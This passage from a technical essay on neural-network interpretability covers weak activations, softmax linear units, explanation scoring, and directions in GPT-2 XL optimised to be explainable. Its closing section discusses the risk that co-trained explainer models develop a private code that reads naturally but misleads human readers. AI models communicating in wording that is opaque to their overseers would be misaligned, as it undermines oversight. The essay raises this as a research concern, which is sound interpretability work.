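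Low scores don't prove that the rest of the activity can't be explained. Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of low scores: the neurons may have no simple explanation, the explanations may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They believe the neurons themselves are a large part of the cause. The simulator also contributes, since the average correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30 when they switched to an older model.

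### Masking one range at a time

A more direct test of weak activations is to remove only those and see whether the output changes. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this with image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five clusters by strength and looked for the logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best described each cluster. They also masked one cluster at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction.

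| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Cluster 2 | 12.9% |
| Cluster 3 | 12.3% |
| Cluster 4 | 11.6% |
| Cluster 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% of all activations | 12.9% |

The weakest cluster had the smallest effect, though not by much, and was the hardest to describe. In 93 per cent of the units that La Rosa and colleagues examined, the method gave it a default description, usually a list of colours, like those it produces for an untrained network with random activations. The method therefore found no concept for the weakest activations in most of these units, but removing them still changed nearly a tenth of the predictions. The tail of the constructed neuron similarly had an effect but no short description.

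However, the weakest cluster probably contains far more activations than the strongest, in which case each weak activation has much less effect, as Oikarinen and Weng also found. Noise could also contribute, since a changed prediction isn't necessarily a worse one. La Rosa and colleagues do not say whether they masked one unit at a time or all of them together. A tenth of all predictions would be a lot for a single unit to change, which suggests that they masked many at once. If so, the result is about the weak activations of a whole layer, and each unit's share could be small.

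In networks with ReLU activations, weaker activations tended to go with general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with more specific objects. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 per cent of 128 units to be polysemantic across the whole range of activations, whereas an earlier study of only the highest activations had put the figure at 31 per cent. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

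### Explanations and causes in language models

For language models, the closest counterpart is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, in which Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and tested whether each neuron activates on everything its explanation describes and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that activate the neuron.

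On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the words that fitted its explanation, and only 50 per cent of the words it activated on fitted the explanation. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Explanations with higher simulation scores did no better within this group.

This test counted any activation above zero, however weak. A low-activation tail would therefore produce many activations that the explanation doesn't cover, but the test doesn't show how strong the uncovered activations were. A tail can't account for the other failure, where the explanation was too broad and fit cases in which the neuron was inactive.

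In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. They built tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". They ran the model on one sentence but set some of its neurons to the activations they have on another sentence from the same template. If those neurons carry the concept, the model's answer should change to suit the other sentence. They chose the neurons by the scores of GPT-4's explanations mentioning the concept, by how well each neuron's activations separated the concept's tokens from other tokens in the test sentences, or at random.

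Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. On numbers they did better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Strong, selective responses evidently matter in language models, though choosing neurons by their activations had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves. The effect was also spread over hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

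These swaps show that a score of 0.8 or a plausible description is a poor guide to which neurons the model relies on for a task. Because the swaps replaced a neuron's whole activation, they don't show how much of its effect comes from weak activations.

### Later work on activation ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, intervened on parts of a neuron's activation range. Their "neurons" are the components of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. They found that a component's activations within a category of text, such as sports or business news, roughly follow a bell curve, and that its centre often differs between categories. They compared two interventions on 30 per cent of the components in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model. One always set these components to zero, and the other set a component to zero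 only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target category.

On news articles, both interventions reduced accuracy on the target category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with full masking and 48 points with range masking. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full masking and to 8.0 with range masking. The similar drop on the target category is expected because the masked range covers nearly all of that category's activations. The smaller damage elsewhere suggests that other text depends on activations outside the masked range, although range masking also changes fewer activations, which should by itself reduce the damage.

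This experiment raises a difficulty for explanations based on the strongest activations, although it doesn't compare strong activations with weak ones, because its ranges belong to categories. If a component's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, the strongest ones are just one edge of the curve rather than a distinct group of spikes. For one component, Haider and colleagues found that articles near the middle of its technology range were about computer chips, while those near the upper edge mixed technology with business.

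Latents in a sparse autoencoder are active far less often than image channels, so the figures from ResNet-50 can't carry over to them. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, zeroing it changes nothing at the other 999, and its direct effect falls entirely on the top 0.1 per cent of tokens. Replacing the latent with its mean would give a very different result, because this changes its value at every token where it is inactive. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 cases in which zeroing a latent had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the latent was never active at the final token, the only position that a probe of the latent would read. An activation can therefore have its effect at a later token, and a measurement that compares activation and effect only at the same token would miss it.

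For latents, the useful question is how the effect divides among the tokens where they are active. Haider and colleagues report that range masking also works for latents, and that it damages other concepts less than masking the whole latent. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, examined weak activations in transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. One latent fired inside the documentation of Python code in the top seven tenths of its activation range, but its weaker activations occurred in various texts unrelated to code. This is a single example, and they did not measure the effect of each tenth separately.

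Quirke and colleagues also tried removing weak activations by training dictionaries whose latents can only be 0 or 1. In a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the average fuzzing score rose or stayed level, but replacing the original computation with the dictionary harmed the model's predictions more than using an ordinary dictionary did. Some of the new latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no latent in the ordinary dictionary fired on more than a tenth. When they weighted the scores by how often each latent fires, the advantage disappeared and often reversed. A single run on a larger model came out better on both counts. They hypothesise that the information from the weak activations had moved into the latents that fire constantly.

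In one of these binary dictionaries, they also sorted the latents by fuzzing score into groups that fired about equally often, then zeroed one group at a time. Two groups with very high scores had a larger effect on the model's loss than the rest. The other groups all had nearly the same effect, so over most of the score range, hard-to-explain latents mattered about as much as easier ones.

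## Softmax linear units: neurons made readable at their strongest activations

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced the activation function in a series of language models to make their neurons easier to read, and asked people to judge the neurons. The models still learned only to predict text, so any optimisation for readability came from the researchers' choice of activation function. The raters looked mainly at strong activations, which top-and-random scoring also emphasises, but the problems turned out to be in the weak ones.

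### A competition between neurons

The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers in most language models. Many of these models use the activation function GeLU, which is roughly $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, so GeLU leaves a strong positive input almost unchanged and reduces a strong negative one to nearly zero. GeLU computes each neuron's activation from that neuron's input alone.

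A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax gives each neuron a fraction, and the fractions add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues give three examples for a layer of four neurons:

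$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{SoLU}(4,1,4,1) &\approx (2,0,2,0) \\ \mathrm{SoLU}(4,0,0,0) &\approx (4,0,0,0) \\ \mathrm{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) &= \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right) \end{aligned}$$

In the first example, the unrounded activations are about 1.9 and 0.02. The inputs differ by a factor of 4 and the activations by a factor of 80, whereas GeLU would turn the same inputs into about 4.0 and 0.85. In the second example, one neuron receives all the input and outputs nearly all of it. In the third, the same total input is spread evenly over four neurons, and each outputs only a quarter of what it receives.

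SoLU therefore keeps a feature with its own neuron at nearly full strength but weakens a feature spread over many neurons. Superposition relies on spreading features this way, so Elhage and colleagues hoped SoLU would push a network to give each feature its own neuron.

### The cost and its repair

In preliminary experiments the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models got worse. A SoLU model typically performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. One would expect this if superposition had improved performance, since a network that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

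Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU, which removed the penalty almost entirely. LayerNorm takes all the activations of a layer at one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Across models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, a model using SoLU with LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger. Results on standard tests were similar overall, though SoLU seemed to help with arithmetic and hurt on trivia questions.

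They had added the LayerNorm in the hope of fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement had another cause, which a short derivation helps to explain. Write $Z$ for the sum $\sum_j \exp(x_j)$, which is the same for every neuron at a given token. Then

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \cdot \exp(x)}{Z}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot \exp(x))$$

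The last step holds because dividing every activation by $Z$ also divides their mean and standard deviation by $Z$, so $Z$ cancels. A network in which each neuron computes $x \cdot \exp(x)$, without the softmax, would produce exactly the same outputs.

The sum $Z$ does change the activations between the SoLU and the LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues set out to interpret. A neuron with an input of 4 has an activation of 1.9 in the first example above, where another neuron also has a large input, and 3.8 in the second. With $x \cdot \exp(x)$ it would have an activation of 218 in both. A simulation score computed from the SoLU activations would generally differ from one computed from the $x \cdot \exp(x)$ activations, although the two networks do the same thing at every later step.

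LayerNorm can also restore a feature that SoLU has weakened. The following table shows this for a layer of five neurons, in which a feature is spread over the second and third.

| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.32, 0.32, 0, 0) | (−0.82, 1.22, 1.22, −0.82, −0.82) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (3.52, 0.04, 0.04, 0, 0) | (2.00, −0.48, −0.48, −0.52, −0.52) |

In the first row, no neuron fires strongly. SoLU reduces the two active neurons to a third of their input, but the standard deviation is also small, so dividing by it leaves them 2.04 above the rest. In the second row, the first neuron has an input of 4 and accounts for most of the standard deviation. The second and third neurons now differ from the two inactive ones by only 0.03, about 65 times less than in the first row.

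The layer can therefore carry two kinds of feature. A feature with its own neuron dominates whenever it is present, and features spread across neurons pass through at the remaining tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe these spread-out features as "smuggled" through the small activations. The constructed neuron's shrunken tail could survive in the same way.

### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret by comparing SoLU models with ordinary models of the same size. The models had 1, 16, 24, 40 or 64 layers, and the largest had 50 billion parameters. They took 60 neurons from each model, 600 in all. The raters were some of the researchers, who saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

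For each neuron, a rater typically read 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed the strength of the activations. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

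In the models with up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35 per cent of the ordinary ones. The gap was similar at four model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, only 42 per cent of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with 33 per cent of the ordinary ones. With 60 neurons of each kind, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily arise by chance. The small sample also makes it uncertain how much the gap narrowed.

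Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. Explanation scores in OpenAI's work also fell steeply as the subject model grew, according to Atkinson and Feucht. But if the concepts had simply become harder to recognise, one might expect the ordinary neurons to do worse too, and they passed about as often at 64 layers as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues also consider that something about deep networks or their training may weaken SoLU's effect, which would be more worrying for anyone who wants to use it in large models.

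"Softmax Linear Units" also reports ratings for another 60 neurons, from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. The share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the shares in the ordinary and SoLU models. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the LayerNorm alone, though 60 neurons give only a rough estimate. One conjecture is that a network that can restore weak activations has less need to make its spread-out features strong in the first place.

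Like top-and-random scoring, the test could favour rules that were too broad. Raters saw only snippets containing a strong activation, so they missed any other text where the rule applied but the neuron did not fire. A neuron could also pass regardless of its weak activations. But two minutes may have been too short for raters to recognise some neurons that do follow a simple rule.

### Weak activations before and after the LayerNorm

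Elhage and colleagues looked for the smuggled features in a variety of neurons that had seemed interpretable. They collected examples from across each neuron's range of activations and compared those from before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that many more of the examples after the LayerNorm were unrelated to the neuron's apparent feature, especially among the weaker activations.

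One of them then checked a single neuron more systematically. It responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they specify a part of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. In the low range, unrelated activations were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues warn that he knew which examples were which, which could have biased the result, but they found the effect striking enough to believe.

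The table above suggests why the two sets of examples should differ. When no neuron fires strongly at a token, the LayerNorm divides by a small number and enlarges every activation. An unrelated SoLU activation that was barely noticeable before the LayerNorm can then rank alongside weak but real responses to "left".

This shows that unrelated activity regains its size, but later layers might still ignore it. The evidence that they use it is the recovery in performance, which Elhage and colleagues call circumstantial. SoLU on its own also makes activations very small when they are spread over a wide layer, which could hamper training even in a network with no superposition. A LayerNorm would fix that too, and this could also explain the recovery. A more informative test would be to set the weak activations of a trained SoLU model to zero and measure how much worse its predictions become.

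*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), an outside comparison, also found that SoLU and GeLU models differ internally in ways that performance tests do not easily reveal. It used stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Feeding a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model's later ones raised the loss more than the reverse. Two SoLU models stitched together better than two GeLU models did, so the problem was not just that SoLU layers are hard to connect. SoLU layers may contain less information that a linear map can extract, which could explain the asymmetry. That would fit the smuggling account, but stitching works on whole layers and can't show whether weak activations are responsible.

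### Whether SoLU was a net gain

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models contain many features that are essential to performance but harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly think they understood everything in the layer. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many features they hadn't been able to find before.

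The best examples in "Softmax Linear Units" come from the first MLP layer, where the researchers had previously made very little progress despite much effort. In SoLU models, they found early neurons that combine the pieces of a word, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to it in English. Later layers had neurons for more abstract properties, including one that fires on numbers only when they are counts of people.

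In a one-layer model, the researchers could also check what a neuron does, because its activation has a direct linear effect on the prediction of the next token, apart from complications due to the LayerNorm. The neuron's outgoing weights therefore show which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Its weights made random-looking fragments in mixed case more likely and common English words less likely. This effect matches the neuron's description, which is better evidence for the description than a list of strong activations. It doesn't rule out smuggled features, though, since the small effects of many neurons can add up to a prediction that none of them would change much alone.

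One of the three raters found a larger improvement than the others. This rater passed about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40 per cent, and all three passed about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. When the researchers compared notes after the test, this rater seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's effect may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but they hesitate to conclude much from one person's ratings.

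The person who paid most attention to weak activations saw the greatest benefit from SoLU, but this does not settle the worry about them. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where SoLU had made the weak ones even smaller. A rater who marks neurons down for visible stray activity will prefer SoLU neurons whether that activity is gone or just too faint to notice. Rating the same neurons after the LayerNorm would help show which is the case.

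Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating itself. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at its strongest activations would often have a single meaning throughout its range. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers try to make the strong activations monosemantic (responsive to a single feature). They now think top examples are probably a poor guide for designing networks with monosemantic neurons, though they may still show which feature a neuron represents most strongly.

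The note leaves in place the finding that people could describe more of the neurons, but it limits what that finding can be used for. In ordinary networks, a clear pattern in a neuron's strongest activations might be decent evidence about its weaker ones. That evidence is less reliable when the activation function was chosen to make the strongest activations clear, because this can favour a function that pushes other features into the weak activations just as much as one that removes them.

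Some of the same researchers later doubted the whole approach. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that neurons could be polysemantic even in models where only one neuron was active at a time, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes the fact that features still passed through small activations as a sign that constraining one part of a network may not remove its incentive for superposition, and as a reason to constrain the whole network.

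SoLU models nevertheless became convenient to study. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for interpreting neurons, tested the method on a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. The paper says that SoLU models have more neurons that represent a single feature, but the ratings support only the weaker claim that more of the neurons have a single recognisable pattern among their strongest activations.

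### Activation functions and simulation scores

The closest counterpart with a language model in place of the raters comes from OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one suggested by team member Gabriel Goh. Explanation scores rose, though OpenAI's summary does not give the size of the gain. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the project's data on GPT-2 XL, also reports that explanation scores increase with sparsity, but gives no figure.

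Such a gain could come from smaller weak activations alone, as it did when the constructed neuron's tail shrank. Some sparse activation functions set weak activations to exactly zero, while SoLU only makes them small. This matters because setting activations to zero erases the differences between them, and a later LayerNorm cannot restore those differences. The network would have to send that information through other neurons or lose it. SoLU keeps the differences at a smaller scale, so LayerNorm can enlarge them. Both kinds of function could raise the simulation score by the same amount, and the loss alone might not distinguish them either, since a network could keep its performance by rerouting the information.

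## Directions in GPT-2 XL optimised to be explainable

The SoLU researchers changed an activation function and otherwise trained their models as usual. In OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, Leo Gao optimised the simulation score directly. Bills and colleagues credit him with the idea and all the experiments on it. Without changing the model, he searched for directions (weighted sums of a layer's neurons) whose activations a language model could explain.

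### Alternating between explanation and direction

Atkinson and Feucht's procedure starts from a random direction in layer 10, which has 6,400 neurons. The explainer and simulator treat this direction as if it were a neuron. The optimiser then holds the simulated activations fixed and moves the direction up the gradient of the correlation. The new direction gets a new explanation, and the process repeats.

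Holding the simulated activations fixed makes it possible to compute the gradient of the score. Changing the direction would normally change the explanation too, but gradients can't be computed through text written by GPT-4. With the simulated activations fixed, the score is a smooth function of the direction's 6,400 weights. The update therefore ignores how the explanation will change in the next round, so each round isn't guaranteed to improve on the last.

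The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Atkinson and Feucht say that 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons, but they don't say how many directions they averaged or how much the scores varied. Layer 10 doesn't seem unusually hard to explain, since *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* gives an average of 0.15 for the whole network. If the 98.5 per cent also refers to the whole network, about 4,600 neurons score higher without any optimisation.

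Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would probably have to rebuild it. The released code's README, as reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, covers explaining, simulating and scoring neurons but lists no data on directions. According to the README, the project also ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GeLU from the original. The median error in an activation was only 0.009 in GPT-2 small, but a direction adds up thousands of activations, so a rerun with the original GeLU might give slightly different scores.

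### What the update aims at

One can work out where the gradient leads. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations of the layer's neurons at a token, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $s$ the simulated activation, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. Write $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, s)$ for the list of covariances between each neuron and the simulation. The score of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is

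$$r(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{c}}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{T}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}}$$

Substituting $\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{1/2}\mathbf{v}$ turns this into

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{c}}{\sigma_s\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

which is largest when $\mathbf{w}$ points the same way as $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{c}$. The best direction is therefore

$$\mathbf{v}^{*} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{c}$$

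The same formula gives the weights of a least-squares regression that predicts $s$ from the neurons. Researchers call such a regression a linear probe and use it to test whether a layer contains some piece of information. The loop thus alternates between naming a concept and fitting a linear detector for it. Gradient ascent moves toward the optimal weights but may stop well short of them.

An ordinary neuron gets a high score when its explanation fits it, but the optimisation loop also moves the direction to fit the explanation. For example, the explanation of the "don't stop" neuron, "stop", was too broad. If the scored text includes "stop" without a negation, the update moves the direction towards responding there too, which makes the explanation more accurate. If the text contains no such case, the update can't correct the mismatch. Adding text on which similar directions fire could supply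 such cases, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does with similar latents.

The best detector for a concept generally differs from the direction along which the network represents it. *stefanhex s shortform* explains this for logistic regression, another kind of probe, in a case where a second feature is uncorrelated with the first but its direction overlaps with the first's. The same can happen with least squares. Suppose that a French place name adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations of two neurons, the past tense adds $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the two features are uncorrelated with equal variance. Reading the activations along $(1, 0)$ picks up some of the past tense, so the correlation with place names is only 0.86. Reading along $(0.8, -0.6)$ cancels the past tense and gives a correlation of 1. The loop would move towards this second direction, which is 37 degrees away from the first.

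The second direction scores perfectly because its reading excludes the past tense, which the two neurons still represent and the network can still use. The optimiser can therefore remove a direction's low-activation tail without changing the network's computation.

### Reading weak activations together

The same property is the best argument for the method. If superposition spreads a feature thinly over many neurons, no single neuron will have a good explanation, but a direction can combine their activity. Suppose each of 100 neurons has a correlation of 0.2 with a concept, and the rest of their activity is independent noise. Their sum has a correlation of 0.90 with the concept. An explanation of any one of these neurons would miss the concept, but the loop could find it from weak activations.

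Changing to another set of axes doesn't reliably make directions easier to explain. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post, applied the scoring method to an MLP layer of Pythia-70M. The layer has 2,048 principal components, which are directions chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. Only the first 30 or so tended to be highly interpretable, and the rest did no better than single neurons. Reaching a score of 0.718 from random starting points is therefore notable, if the score holds up on fresh text.

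### Fresh text

With 6,400 adjustable weights, an excellent fit can be pure chance. A sample of ten excerpts has 640 tokens. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, some direction will reproduce any list of 640 numbers perfectly, including random ones. For larger samples, suppose someone shuffles the simulated activations at random among $N$ tokens and then fits the best direction. The expected squared correlation is

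$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \frac{6400}{N-1}$$

With 12,400 tokens, or 194 excerpts, a meaningless fit would still reach a correlation of about 0.718. Reducing this to 0.1 would take 640,000 tokens, or 10,000 excerpts. These figures are the worst case, because a few gradient steps would overfit less than a complete regression.

The loop also gives some protection against chance fits. If each round searches a large body of text for the excerpts that activate the direction most strongly, a direction fitted to noise will probably produce a set of unrelated excerpts, and the next explanation will score badly. The average score of 0.718 is good evidence if no gradient step used the excerpts behind the final scores, but it is inflated by an unknown amount if the last update used them.

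The random starting direction can also cause problems on new text. A gradient computed from 640 tokens can only move the direction within the space those tokens span, which has at most 639 dimensions. About 90 per cent of the starting direction's squared length lies outside this space, and that part stays unchanged as long as the loop uses the same excerpts. This random part adds no variation to the scored sample, but on other text it would add a tail of low activations that no explanation covers.

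Even an accurate top-and-random score barely tests the weak activations. Suppose a direction scores 0.718 on the sample from the constructed neuron, which has 20 concept tokens in 640. The simulation then accounts for 52 per cent of the variance. If the other 48 per cent comes from weak activations that vary by the same amount at every token, the score falls to 0.06 on ordinary text with one concept token in 10,000. If it comes only from differences in spike height, the score stays at about 0.72. The reported average is compatible with both cases.

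The latents in the 2023 post included a bias and a ReLU, which together set weak activations to zero. Without the bias, the latents still got better top-and-random scores than neurons or random directions, but on random fragments alone their explanations became essentially useless for predicting where activity was high or low. These directions came from a dictionary, not from the loop, but Gao's directions are also weighted sums without a threshold, so they could well have the same weakness.

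A direction can also score well under top-and-random scoring by tracking the topic of a whole excerpt. The post reports this for some coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. These coordinates stayed high throughout excerpts that consisted largely of numbers. Explanations such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" distinguished those excerpts from random ones but did not predict the differences between tokens within an excerpt. On the combined sample, these coordinates scored as well on average as the learned latents, though the latents scored better on the strong excerpts alone and on the random ones alone.

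An optimiser could exploit this. For example, a direction might average 5 in each of the five strong excerpts and 0 in each of the random ones, and fluctuate within every excerpt with a standard deviation of 2.5. A simulator that predicts a positive constant for the strong excerpts and 0 for the others would score 0.71, although it predicts none of the fluctuations. Separate scores for the strong and random excerpts would each expose the problem.

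### Whether the network uses the direction

A detector shows that the layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation for ordinary neurons. A neuron that activates on full stops might help capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Zhang and Wang likewise regard their criteria for interpretable units as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which depends on what later layers do with a unit.

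The gap can be wider for a direction than for a neuron. Suppose two neurons have identical outgoing weights, so that later layers receive only the sum of their activations. If the difference between their activations happens to track French place names, the direction $(1, -1)$ will score well, even though later layers never receive that difference. In GPT-2 XL, a layer's 6,400 neurons write their output into a vector of only 1,600 numbers, so there is a space of at least 4,800 dimensions in which the activations can change without affecting the output. On average, at least three quarters of a random starting direction's squared length lies in that space, and the correlation does not favour directions outside it.

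Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable substitute for the ablation score on ordinary neurons, but this may not hold for optimised directions. An ordinary neuron sends its activation through its own outgoing weights, so predicting the activation well usually means predicting its contribution well. The optimiser can raise the correlation by choosing a direction whose activation is easier to predict, but this doesn't make the direction more important to the network. For the direction $(1, -1)$ above, the ablation score is undefined, because replacing the activation with either the simulation or the mean changes no output, and the formula divides zero by zero.

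Ablating a direction also requires choosing how to change the activations, a choice that is easy to overlook with a neuron. In the past-tense example, a place name adds $(1, 0)$ to the two neurons, which raises the reading along the detector $(0.8, -0.6)$ by 0.8. Producing the same rise by moving the activations along the detector adds $(0.64, -0.48)$ instead. The network might respond quite differently to that change, since it also reduces the second neuron's activation, which a place name never does.

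Such an intervention can make an unused signal look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines activation patching, in which a researcher takes the component along one direction from the activations on one text and inserts it into the activations on another. Suppose the first of two neurons tracks place names but later layers don't use it, while the second never varies in ordinary text but strongly affects the output when it does. The direction $(1, 1)$ detects place names perfectly. Patching along it from a text with a place name to one without changes both neurons by 0.5, and the second neuron shifts the output, which makes it look as though the network had used the place name.

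Nothing in the loop penalises this kind of direction. A neuron that doesn't vary in the scored text has no effect on the correlation, so its weight stays at its random starting value. A more convincing test would be to record how the whole layer changes when the concept appears naturally, then check whether reversing exactly that change alters the output.

### Many starts, few concepts

Running the loop many times produces a collection of explainable directions, but they may not describe the layer as a whole. A large share of the random starts could converge on the same common concept if it is easy to name and detect. OpenAI remarked that most of the neurons scoring at least 0.8 were not very interesting, and directions selected for high scores may not be much more interesting.

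Two of the directions could have low cosine similarity, meaning that they point different ways, and still represent the same concept. Two runs could end with the same detector within the space that the scored text spans, while each keeps its own random weights outside it. If those random weights still make up 90 per cent of each direction's squared length, the cosine similarity would be only about 0.1. Comparing the directions' explanations, or their activations on fresh text, would be a better check for duplicates.

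Even a thousand distinct directions would leave 5,400 dimensions of the layer undescribed. A dictionary has to reconstruct the layer's activations, but the loop scores each direction separately and doesn't penalise the collection for what it leaves out. There are also signals that no direction can capture. In the constructed pair of neurons with tails $t$ and $t \cdot x$, every weighted sum of the two is uncorrelated with $x$, since recovering $x$ takes a nonlinear step.

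A control experiment would help show what the loop contributes. Someone could write a list of arbitrary concepts, have the simulator predict activations for each, and fit a direction to each prediction. If these directions scored about as well on fresh text as those from the loop, a high score would mostly reflect how much information can be read from the layer, and would be weak evidence of which units the network uses.

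### A private code between models

Optimising explanations for use by a language model could also produce text that works for the model but misleads people. Human raters preferred higher-scoring explanations, which is some reassurance about ordinary neurons, but a mismatch could still arise when optimisation changes the direction.

Suppose the explanation is "names of the seasons", and the simulator also predicts a strong activation at "fall" in "a fall from a ladder". For an ordinary neuron that responds only to seasons, this mistake lowers the score. The optimisation loop instead shifts the direction towards responding to this use of "fall" as well, which raises the score. The explanation still reads naturally, so a person might well prefer it, but they would now predict the direction's activations less accurately than the simulator does.

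GPT-4's weights stay fixed in this loop, so it can't learn a new language for writing and reading the explanations. The risk is greater when researchers train the models that do this. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* raises a related objection to teaching explainers a more precise fragment of English, which is that one might as well use a programming language if people need special training to read the explanations.

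More recent work has kept the subject model fixed and optimised the explanations instead. For a given direction, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) searches for the explanation whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones. This corresponds to the first half of Gao's loop. Because the direction is fixed, simulator errors can lead to a bad explanation without changing the direction itself. The paper takes its training directions from sparse autoencoders and uses the explanations it finds to train an explainer.

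Natural language autoencoders, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) credits to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, go further by training two language models. The verbaliser describes a whole activation vector in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the subject model. The developers therefore first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Both models thus begin by working with ordinary English, but rewarding only reconstruction doesn't ensure that they continue to do so. As that paper's title suggests, a description may also identify an activation without explaining what it does.

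*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the term "co-adapted private code" for wording that works only between a verbaliser and the reconstructor trained with it. The test is to give the same descriptions to an independent reconstructor. The paper measures reconstruction by the cosine similarity between the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and the real one $\mathbf{h}$, adjusted for chance:

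$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}) - \mathrm{floor}}{1 - \mathrm{floor}}$$

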